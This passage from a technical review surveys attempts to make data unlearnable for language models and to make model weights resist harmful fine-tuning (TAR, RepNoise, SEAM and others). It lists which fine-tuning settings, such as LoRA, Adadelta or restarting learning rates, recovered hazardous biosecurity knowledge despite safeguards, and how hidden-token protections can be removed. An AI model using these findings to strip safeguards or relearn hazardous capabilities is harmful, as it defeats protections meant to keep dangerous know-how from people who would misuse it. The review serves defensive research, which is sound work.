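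*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring protections by how much extra data, computing power and adaptation a trainer needs to get a usable model. This would suit protections that are temporary obstacles better than a single success rate. The survey also found that researchers still test most protections against trainers who make little or no effort to adapt.

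### Which premises apply beyond data

Part of the argument applies to anything its publisher can't take back. People can keep copies, study the protection for as long as they like, and try methods invented after the release. They can fail many times in private and need to succeed only once, and the publisher can't fix the copies they already have. A developer who releases weights designed to resist fine-tuning is in the same position.

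Other premises depend on facts about pictures and how people use them. Because a protected photograph must still look like the person, a model that processes images more as people do has a good chance of recognising the face. A face or an established style stays much the same for years, so old copies are worth keeping. People can't control every picture of themselves, and one unprotected copy may be enough to defeat the protection. Huge numbers of people use the same few protection tools, and a trainer can use those tools to make as many pairs of original and protected pictures as they need.

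The trainer can also use old pictures to train any new model. But someone who wants to use the abilities stored in particular released weights has to start from those weights. A better model from elsewhere would replace them without defeating their protection.

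## Can text be made unlearnable for language models?

The protections described so far are for images, but a language model would learn a hazardous skill, such as how to make a toxin, mainly from text. Researchers have tried to make text unlearnable since at least 2023. The early methods worked on tasks in which each text has one label, but language models don't normally train that way.

### Why text is harder than images

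A pixel value can change from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but a word can't be changed so slightly. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) gives the example of "I love you", which can become "I the you" when one word changes. Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so someone protecting text can't follow a gradient in small steps and has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens. Some characters, such as zero-width spaces, are invisible on a screen, but a program can delete them and leave the words intact, whereas noise is much harder to separate from a picture.

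The training task is different too. An image classifier predicts one label per picture, so one pattern per class can bring its loss close to zero. A language model predicts every token from the ones before it:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens. A page of 500 tokens contains 500 prediction problems, and if hidden hints revealed the answers to 25 of them, the other 475 would still change the weights. The trainer also usually starts from a pretrained model, and doing so made image protections less effective.

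### Words that give away the label

Li and colleagues adapted the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues by replacing one word in each text. A network represents each word w as a list of numbers e_w, called its embedding. Replacing w with another word s changes the loss by about

(e_s − e_w) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_w. One pass forwards and backwards through the network is enough to estimate this change for every position and every possible replacement. The algorithm makes the replacement that lowers the loss most, trains the surrogate for 10 to 30 steps, and searches again. For film reviews, the replacement also had to be similar in meaning. With a loose limit, "award-winning" could replace "charming". A strict limit produced "lovely", but such replacements protected the data poorly.

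The full search was unnecessary, because the first set of replacements, computed on a network with random weights, protected film reviews and news articles better than the final set. In each of the four news categories, five words made up at least 91% of these first replacements, and no two categories shared a word, so the replacements revealed an article's category.

Li and colleagues then made such hints by hand, for example by ending positive reviews with an exclamation mark and negative ones with an at sign. These hints kept BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, from learning to classify reviews. Its gradients had almost vanished after about 250 training steps. When only the "World" news articles had a hint, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of clean World articles and 93% of the others. Symbols around the answers also kept a 125-million-parameter model from learning to find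 answers in a passage. The researchers did not test any countermeasures, and a trainer who noticed the symbols could delete them.

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, look for less obvious hints. Their method, RegText, needs no surrogate model. It searches the dataset for rare words that occur mostly with one label, such as the name of the director Christopher Nolan in positive film reviews. The score of a word w for a label y is

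log₂[p(w, y)³ / (p(w) p(y))] − 2 log₂(1 + F_w)

where p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(w) and p(y) are how often each occurs, and F_w is the word's count. The first term favours words tied to the label. The second lowers the score of common words such as "good", which really do express an opinion. RegText then inserts the highest-scoring words at random positions, up to ten times per text.

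| Task and model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on original text | After fine-tuning on RegText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Film reviews, GPT-4o-mini | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| News topics, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5% | 91.0% | 38.0% |
| News topics, GPT-4o-mini | 77.9% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Mixed opinion tasks, Mistral-7B | 15.4% | 66.1% | 57.9% |

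The protection was strong for news topics but weak for the mixed tasks, where Mistral-7B kept most of its improvement. The choice of words explains only part of the effect, since inserting random words caused more than half of the loss on the mixed tasks. There, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.3 points from the original text, 20.3 from text with random words inserted, and 12.5 from RegText. When the trainer randomly replaced words with synonyms and added spelling mistakes, the gain from RegText rose to 18.5 points. Putting clean examples in the prompt of the fine-tuned model made its answers worse.

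Java and colleagues also report that Li and colleagues' word replacements had almost no effect on most of these models. But the search for replacements is so slow that Java's team altered only 3,200 of 96,000 news articles and 500 of 22,500 film reviews. Image protections also fail when nearly all the data is clean, so this comparison is not a fair test of the older method.

### Tokens that absorb the training signal

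*ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has the narrower goal of keeping a model from memorising one person's text, such as an email or a medical record. It doesn't try to make the model worse at anything else. The method hides extra tokens in a web page, either as invisible characters or as text that the page's formatting keeps off the screen.

The method builds on the idea that a model memorises a text mainly through its hardest tokens, because these produce the largest loss. A small model, GPT-2, finds those tokens, and the most effective version of the method then splits them with invisible characters. For example, GPT-2 normally reads "language" as one token, but a zero-width space inside the word turns it into four unusual tokens. Training then mostly teaches the model to predict these fragments, which never occur in ordinary text.

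The researchers measured memorisation by how well an attacker could tell which texts a model had trained on, with 1 meaning perfect accuracy and 0.5 meaning guessing. Among language models, ExpShield worked best on GPT-2 trained on medical dialogues, where it lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.55 even though the researchers had prepared the model to leak more than usual. For Llama-2-7B, the largest model tested, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.63. Both results required about as many hidden tokens as visible ones.

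Preventing memorisation didn't stop all learning. In a test with 80% of the texts protected, the model's loss on the original versions of the protected texts still fell about a third as much as it did without protection. Some of that improvement probably came from the unprotected texts, which covered the same subject.

Filters for unusual text could not easily pick out lightly protected pages, and further training on clean news articles made the protected texts even harder to identify. However, Liu and colleagues assume that the trainer does not deliberately try to remove the hidden tokens. They concede that a trainer could delete every known invisible character, or take a picture of the page and convert it back to text. They expect few to bother, because checking hundreds of billions of tokens is expensive and discarding suspicious pages is easier.

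### Fluent rewriting

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, protect questions and instructions by rewriting them in natural language. They train a rewriting model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a small batch of questions. The answers stay the same.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate language model takes one fine-tuning step on the batch.
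3. The protector measures the surrogate's loss on a few clean questions. A higher loss earns a higher reward, with deductions if the rewritten text is unnatural or its meaning has changed too much.

This brings back the loss on clean data, which the simpler image methods left out, but it imitates a training run with only one step. In one example, the rewriting model added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which was also the surrogate.

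| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
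| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

The average loss of 17.7 points compares with less than 3 points for every older method in the same test. But a trainer with some clean test questions would notice that fine-tuning had made the model worse on three of the datasets, and could go back to the original model. Keeping the better model for each dataset gives an average of 62.4%, so the protection lowers this trainer's average by only 7 points. On competition mathematics, the model still gained 13.8 points, compared with the 17.8 it would have gained from the original text.

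Zhao and colleagues report that the protection largely survived paraphrasing, removal of punctuation and adversarial training, though adversarial training weakened it most. Unlike most image protections, it also remained effective when protected data was mixed with clean data. With 20% of the training questions protected and the rest clean questions from a similar dataset, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 40.8%, compared with 91.2% without protected questions.

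Results for other models varied more. Accuracy on RACE fell by 14.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B but by only 1.3 for Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, TextCloak reduced accuracy from 55.6% to 16.5%, but adding five random tokens to each question reduced it to 12.3%. Some of the large drops may therefore come from fragile fine-tuning and not from anything specific to the rewriting.

### Protecting what a model writes

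Companies that sell access to a language model face a related problem, because customers can train their own models on its answers. In this process, called distillation, the company's model is the teacher and the customer's model is the student. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, are especially useful for training the student.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token, so that a student learns less from the result. The company doesn't know the student, so it uses a proxy model with weights θ_P and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on a chosen task. If the proxy takes one small training step on a token x, its loss on the task changes in proportion to

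∇ℓ(θ_P) · ∇ln p(x; θ_P)

The company wants tokens for which this number is high, but calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. The same number also gives the rate at which ln p(x) changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes it worse at the task. The company can therefore make one slightly worse copy of the proxy in advance and compare the two:

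Δ(x) = [ln p(x; θ_P + ε∇ℓ) − ln p(x; θ_P)] / ε

Here ε is a small number. The teacher, with weights θ_T, then chooses token x with a probability proportional to

exp[ln p(x; θ_T)/τ + λΔ(x)]

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher would choose the first of two tokens with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the probability of the second rises to 64%.

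In tests on mathematics problems, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and student were different models with 3 billion each. The teacher could still answer 70% of problems correctly while the student did worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Accuracy scores miss much of the harm to ordinary users. In one published trace, from a setting where the teacher's accuracy was about 71%, the answer began by repeating the word "fiber" and remarking on XML-RPC requests, then gave a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can also switch to another language in the middle of an English answer. It proposes judging such defences by how readable the reasoning is as well as by the final answer. *Hiding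 in Plain Sight* (2026) instead alters only the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning most depends on, and reports that students still learn less from the altered text.

A student's developer can also continue training after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter model from protected traces, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse than an unprotected one after distillation, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The student also did better than if it had never seen the traces. Only the highest strength had a lasting effect, and at that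 strength the teacher was of little use. The models were small and the tests covered only mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

### Could hazardous text be published in unlearnable form?

A journal might want to publish a paper on a dangerous virus so that scientists could read it but language models couldn't learn from it. The experiments above tested whether models could classify reviews and news, answer exam questions, solve mathematics problems or memorise particular documents, but not whether they could learn from a paper like this. The medical exam questions come closest, and Zhao and colleagues leave high-stakes subjects to future work. Savani and colleagues note that a company could choose the loss ℓ to target almost any ability of the student, which would include a hazardous one, but they tested only mathematics.

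The existing methods probably would not stop a model from learning hazardous tasks. Hints that reveal a label offer little protection when a model trains on the whole text. TextCloak changes only the question, but the dangerous part of a set of hazardous instructions is the answer. ExpShield makes exact wording harder to memorise, but someone who wants to make a toxin needs the procedure, not the exact wording.

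Any text that a person can read can also be paraphrased. A trainer can copy the visible words, ask another language model to explain them in a different order, and train on the explanation. The facts survive this, but hidden characters and odd word choices may not. Javaheri and colleagues observe that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail after rephrasing. TextCloak did better in its own paraphrasing test, but a light paraphrase can leave a phrase added to a question intact, and a trainer could instead write new questions about the same facts.

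Liu and colleagues argue that cleaning the entire web may be too expensive, but cost is a weak obstacle for someone seeking one hazardous skill, who may need only a small collection of documents. That person may not even need to train a model on the documents, because a capable model can use a document placed in its prompt. In the TextCloak study, three people and three language models gave the rewritten questions an average rating of 2.91 out of 3 for usefulness to a reader.

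Unlearnable text could still help when developers collect hazardous documents by accident and would rather not train on them. But these developers can also remove the documents before pretraining, and a visible label would make that easier than hidden noise would.

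## How are model weights made to resist harmful fine-tuning?

Altering hazardous text offers little protection, so a developer can instead try to release a model that learns poorly from such text. In most methods, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning before release and adjusts the weights until the simulated fine-tuning fails.

### The bilevel problem for weights

Someone who protects images chooses noise so that training on the noisy images ends with weights that do badly on clean ones. For weights, let θ₀ be the released weights and L_harm the loss on the harmful task. The protector has to

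maximise over θ₀: L_harm(θₖ) − μ · L_useful(θ₀)

where θₖ results from k steps of training on L_harm, starting from θ₀

The first term is the harmful loss after a simulated attack. The second keeps the released model good at ordinary tasks, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term covers trainability, the requirement that harmless fine-tuning still works.

The outer variable is now the model's starting weights. Noise changes the inner loss, so it can move the minimum to a place where the model is useless. The starting weights don't change that loss, because the outside trainer controls the harmful data. If training always found the lowest possible harmful loss, the choice of starting weights would make no difference. The protector therefore needs starting weights from which training gets stuck or takes longer than the trainer can keep going. This is easier when the trainer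 freezes some weights, as in LoRA, because the frozen weights limit how the model can change, but the trainer decides whether to freeze them.

In one respect the problem is easier than the one for data. After a single training step, θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L_harm(θ₀), and the chain rule gives

∂L_harm(θ₁)/∂θ₀ = (I − ηH) ∇L_harm(θ₁)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the harmful loss at θ₀. If the protector drops H, the ordinary gradient at the end of the attack is left, and the protector applies it directly to the starting weights. This first-order approximation comes from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that learn new tasks quickly. People who compute noise have no such shortcut. Noise affects a training step only through second derivatives, so dropping those would leave a gradient of zero.

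The approximation becomes less accurate as the attack gets longer. Suppose each step removes a tenth of the remaining error in some direction. After 64 steps, only about 0.1% (0.9⁶⁴) of any change to the starting weights in that direction remains, but the approximation treats the whole change as remaining.

### Blocking one task in a small model

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed task blocking, which means making a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In their experiment, they tried to keep a language model able to identify a person's profession from a short biography while preventing it from learning to identify the person's gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a network with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

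Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats three steps:

1. Take a copy of the model, add an output layer for the harmful task, and fine-tune the copy for several steps.
2. Measure the harmful loss after each of these steps. Change the released weights to raise the average of these losses and to lower the loss on the profession task.
3. Change the simulated attacker's learning rate and initial output layer to lower the harmful loss, so that the next attack is stronger.

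The model was BERT-tiny, which has only about 4 million parameters, so the researchers could afford to differentiate through the inner training steps.

When a task has only two possible answers, a protector can raise the loss by making the model always give the wrong one, but an attacker could then swap the answers. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues' method, MLAC, fits the best linear correction to the model's outputs before it measures the harmful loss. Noise added to images can have the same weakness, since Fowl and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by relabelling their altered pictures. This is only an analogy, because Henderson and colleagues worked on models rather than altered data.

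To test the blocked model, Henderson and colleagues let the attacker try 50 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. The model learned the gender task hardly better than a network with random weights, however many training examples it was given. Sixteen simulated steps were enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. Without simulated steps, the method is the same as an older one that only removes gender information from the released model, and fine-tuning succeeded as if there had been no defence. Effective noise for images did not always require simulated steps, since Fowl and colleagues had computed theirs against a frozen network.

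The blocked model did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny after fine-tuning on professions, but it had an advantage because MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left fine-tuning for other harmless tasks to future work.

### Image generators

IMMA applies the same idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Other researchers had developed ways to "erase" a style or type of object from the generator, but Zheng and Yeh found that, without IMMA, a few epochs of LoRA fine-tuning brought it back. In IMMA, the inner problem is to relearn what was erased, and the outer problem is to make the loss from that relearning as high as possible.

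Zheng and Yeh's method, IMMA, approximates relearning with one gradient step per round. To make up for such a short attack, each round continues from the previous round's state instead of starting again, and the protector copies into the model any attacked weights that are also weights of the model. The protector then changes the model's weights to raise the loss on a different batch of images. When Zheng and Yeh left out either the continuation or the copying, the generator could learn the unwanted content again. IMMA changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image, but its objective has no term that protects other concepts.

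In the main test, a classifier checked how often the generator produced recognisable examples of ten types of object. Erasure had reduced the average rate to 1.3%. Three epochs of LoRA raised it to 45.5% without IMMA and 2.2% with it. IMMA's effect was smaller for nudity. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion, the erased model produced about 60% less nudity after fine-tuning on unsafe images without IMMA, and about 80% less with it. When the attacker used DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a particular object from a few photographs, IMMA failed for two of the ten test objects, a chair and a lighthouse, because the generated images were slightly more like the real objects with IMMA than without it.

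Zheng and Yeh compared IMMA with MIST, a data-protection tool that adds noise to pictures. Both stopped the generator from learning an object from uncompressed photographs, but JPEG compression, which can destroy the added noise, defeated MIST. Compression doesn't change the generator's weights, and IMMA still worked after it, provided that the protector had included compressed images in the simulated attack.

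### Longer attacks and steadier losses

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning at a time. In each simulation, they randomly chose a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01 and a batch size between 50 and 250, and either kept the model's last layer or replaced it with a random one. They added up the losses over each simulation and used the first-order approximation to update the starting weights. Between simulations, they trained the model on its original task to preserve that ability.

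The usual cross-entropy loss made this process unstable. If the model gives the right class a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. As the protector succeeds, p falls and the gradient grows, so the updates get larger when they should be shrinking. Deng and colleagues instead minimised −ln(1 − p), whose gradient has size p. At p = 0.01, the first gradient has size 0.99 and the second has size 0.01. Liu, Wang and Gao had the same problem in their earlier game between protector and trainer for data, and they also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that could converge. The mathematics is similar, but SOPHON does not build on the work with data.

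The researchers pretrained an image classifier on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tried to make it resist fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the trainer fine-tunes the whole model. The third row is an earlier defence, non-transferable learning, which makes a model bad at a task without simulating fine-tuning.

| Starting weights | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
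|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Original model | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. The researchers also blocked a diffusion model from learning to restore noisy pictures of faces. After 20 epochs its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

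The trainer in the table used the Momentum optimiser. With Adam or Adadelta, which adjust the step size for each weight, accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30. Accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, more than ten points above training from scratch, which they define as a partial success for the attacker. The defence still slowed the attacker, who needed about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch does. The simulated attacks also used Adam, so the main reason the defence weakened was the length of the real attack, which ran for 12,500 steps (50 epochs) compared with 50 steps in the simulation.

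### Language models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought simulated attacks to a model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method is called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). To block hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

1. Train the model to turn hazardous text into random internal features. This first safeguard is easy to remove.
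2. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps on hazardous text, in some runs after a period of harmless text.
3. At intervals along this run, test the copy on other hazardous text and compute the gradient that would make its predictions less certain. Add these gradients together.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and apply the sum to them. At the same time, keep the model's predictions and internal features on ordinary text close to what they were.
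5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds.

In step 3, Tamirisa and colleagues maximise entropy rather than the attacker's loss. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions and is highest when all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. When the protector maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the attack's first few steps, but it then fell and the attack succeeded. When the protector maximised entropy, it stayed high throughout the simulated attack after enough rounds.

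The hazardous-knowledge scores come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test related expert knowledge but avoid the most dangerous details. Guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 24 or 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, excluding subjects related to the hazardous knowledge.

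| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best older defence after attack | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

An average can hide attacks that work, and an outside trainer needs only one. All the simulated attacks on biosecurity changed every weight and used a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. Real attacks close to this generally failed, and several others did not:

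| Attack on the biosecurity safeguard | Accuracy on biosecurity questions |
|---|---|
| Same settings as in a simulated attack, but 500 steps | 25% |
| Adadelta optimiser | 43–44% |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts | 52–53% |
| Learning rate of 0.000002 | 60–61% |
| LoRA | 62–68% |

Protectors can add an attack to the simulation once they know about it. An earlier version of TAR failed against attackers who mixed stages of harmless and hazardous training. Adding such attacks to the simulation reduced the model's accuracy after these attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and also helped against other attacks. The closest idea in research on unlearnable data is robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues made by simulating the trainer's adversarial training. That noise also worked best when the simulated training matched the real training. TAR's inspiration came from adversarial training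 and meta-learning, so this too is only an analogy.

The researchers weakened their claims about how long TAR lasts as they checked them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues posted a 2024 preprint with the same title as the published paper, reporting resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, with some attacks as long as 5,000 steps. In the published paper, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps. A fault in a software library had caused it to ignore the random seeds, so the test attacks had used the training examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already covered. With other orders, the safeguard reliably held for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied. The researchers also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and retrained the models without it.

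TAR did less to preserve refusals. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of test attacks and the TAR model with 63.9%. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model complied more often than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

### Removing harmful information from the features

A protector can also leave out the simulated attack and change how the model represents harmful text. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to avoid harmful answers and leaves intact the internal features it would need to write them. Fine-tuning then has little to learn. Their method, RepNoise, minimises a loss with three parts:

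L_useful + α · L_noise − β · L_harm

The first part of the training objective preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second measures how far the features of harmful text are from random noise in every layer and pushes them closer to it. If the features were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text. The third part raises the model's loss on harmful answers.

The middle part was essential. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and a classifier scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate. A model defended with only the first and last parts reached 0.77, while one defended with all three reached only 0.12. When the attacker instead trained the model to write toxic text, the score was 0.71 without a defence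 and 0.07 with RepNoise.

The result without the noise term is analogous to experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who used a new last layer to bring out useful features in networks trained on protected images. Similarly, raising a language model's loss on harmful data may mainly damage the final steps that turn features into words, which are easy to retrain. RepNoise is also analogous to the mutual-information account of unlearnable data, in which noise works by making a network's features less informative about clean images.

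Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise also works against harmful examples that the protector never used, as long as they come from the same distribution. The extent of this protection is disputed. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, about as many as a model with ordinary safety training.

### Making gradient descent slow

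Condition-number immunization, the method of Zheng, Bai and colleagues, makes the harmful task slow to learn for a trainer who fits a linear classifier on fixed features. With a squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The learning rate η can't be much larger than 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature, or training becomes unstable. In the direction with the smallest curvature, the error then shrinks by a factor of only

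1 − λ_min/λ_max = 1 − 1/κ

per step, where κ is the condition number. Halving this error takes about 7 steps if κ is 10 and about 6,900 if κ is 10,000.

The curvatures depend on how the features of the training examples vary. The protector changes the network so that the features of harmful examples vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, while features for the original task stay well spread. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as raising the condition number of the harmful task's feature Gram matrix, which holds the features' products with one another.

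TensorClog is the closest of the methods for data, since it also tried to make training stall at a high loss. But slow training is a weaker obstacle than missing information, because a trainer can avoid most of the delay by fitting the linear classifier with an exact formula, or by first rescaling the features so that they vary equally in all directions.

CLAMP is meant to last longer and to cover more kinds of model, including image generators, classifiers and language models. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, it reshapes fine-tuning so that training towards the harmful task "stays contractive" over thousands of steps. An update rule is contractive if it brings any two nearby sets of weights closer together. Under repeated updates, the weights then settle instead of drifting far away, which presumably keeps the model near weights that are bad at the harmful task. This loosely resembles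 what Wu and colleagues found with one-pixel shortcuts, where networks settled on the shortcuts close to their starting weights and never reached a better solution.

Li and colleagues describe work on unlearnable data as parallel to immunization. They note that altered images can teach a network a shortcut while the useful information remains in the images. They suspect that immunized models similarly keep abilities that a different attack can bring out, as several of their own attacks did.

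### Making harmful training destructive

After an attack fails against TAR, the model's general knowledge is also poor. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) try to produce this effect deliberately. Their method, SEAM, is meant to keep a mild attack from making the model harmful and to ensure that a strong one ruins it.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on ordinary data. One small step of harmful training changes the loss on ordinary data by approximately

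−η g_a · g_b = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

If the gradient for the harmful task and the gradient for everything else point in opposite directions, their cosine similarity is −1, and training the model on the harmful task makes it worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to lower this similarity. A second term raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more training steps and does more damage to the model. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep its ordinary abilities stable.

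Lowering the cosine requires the derivative of a gradient, and for a large model the full Hessian is out of reach. The derivative involves the Hessian only multiplied by a vector v, and the protector can estimate that product from two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number, set to 0.001 in the experiments. Savani and colleagues used a similar comparison of two slightly different models to choose tokens that teach a student model badly. For Llama-2-7B, SEAM needed 500 training steps, 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones.

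Gradient alignment is the data protection method closest to SEAM. In gradient alignment, the protector changes the images to alter the direction of the training gradient. In SEAM, the protector changes the weights instead, because the attacker supplies the data. Wang and colleagues compare SEAM with other defences for models, so the link to gradient alignment is again an analogy.

Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models stayed at minimal harmfulness under weak attacks and collapsed under strong ones with high learning rates and a lot of harmful data. But SEAM is designed to stop someone who trains on harmful data alone. Suppose the gradients for the harmful and ordinary tasks both have length 1 and their cosine is c. A trainer who follows their sum with learning rate η lowers both losses by about η(1 + c) per step. With a cosine of −0.5, mixing in ordinary data would at first improve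 the model at both tasks, at half the speed expected if the tasks were unrelated. Only a cosine of exactly −1 would prevent this, and the angle can change during training.

### What the defences cost

Simulating attacks takes a lot of computation. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 steps of fine-tuning, nearly a hundred times as many as in one of the 500-step attacks it was meant to stop. This required eight A100 GPUs. SOPHON used three parallel simulations for 800 rounds, or 120,000 steps in total, on a much smaller model. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened TAR's simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for more of a 1,000-step attack. More computation can therefore add some resistance, but the amount needed grows with the size of the model and the length of the attack. RepNoise and SEAM avoid most of this computation because they do not simulate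 whole training runs.

These methods also make models less capable for ordinary users. In tests of IMMA, the share of recognisable images of the nine object types not meant to be blocked fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, a limitation that Zheng and Yeh acknowledge. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The protector can choose a milder version with a quarter of the weight on resistance. This raised the biosecurity model's general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised its hazardous knowledge score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. Part of the loss in general knowledge comes from the first safeguard, which alone reduced the score from 67.3% to 59.7%.

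The effect of these defences on harmless fine-tuning is less clear, because few of the tests compare the defended model with the original. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model could still learn, but without the same test on the original Llama, the result doesn't show whether it learned as much as the original would have. Zheng and Yeh conclude that IMMA does not hurt a generator's ability to learn other objects, but their measure shows only that the defence changed images of other objects less than images of the blocked one. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models can still learn legitimate tasks.

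Two design choices affect which harmless users this protection hinders. SOPHON's loss −ln(1 − p) uses the labels of the harmful task, so a protector could block the recognition of race in photographs of faces while leaving other uses of the same photographs possible. An alternative loss, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes, needs no labels but blocks every classification task on those images. With TAR, harmless users must make sure their data contains nothing similar to the blocked material, because training on it could ruin the model. This might be hard for a hospital that wants to use its infectious-disease records to fine-tune a model with a biosecurity safeguard.

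The protector also needs examples of whatever the model must not learn. Henderson and colleagues warn that collecting them creates risks for the people who read or label the material, and that it puts harmful data in one place. For chemical security, Tamirisa and colleagues used a private dataset of hazardous text. Small developers may not have access to such a dataset, and nobody can collect examples of a harmful use they didn't foresee.

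## Can training be made safe by leaving nothing harmful to learn?

Defences for released weights have to work against a trainer who controls the whole training run. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data has an easier task, because it controls the run. It can use the idea behind error-minimising noise: an example changes the weights very little if its loss is already close to zero. Huang and colleagues lowered the loss by altering pictures, but the company can do so by making the model show the harmful behaviour during training only.

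### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, store the temporary behaviour in "security vectors", a small set of extra parameters in the form of a LoRA module. Their method works as follows:

1. Freeze the language model's weights and train the extra parameters on harmful questions and answers, until the model gives harmful answers.
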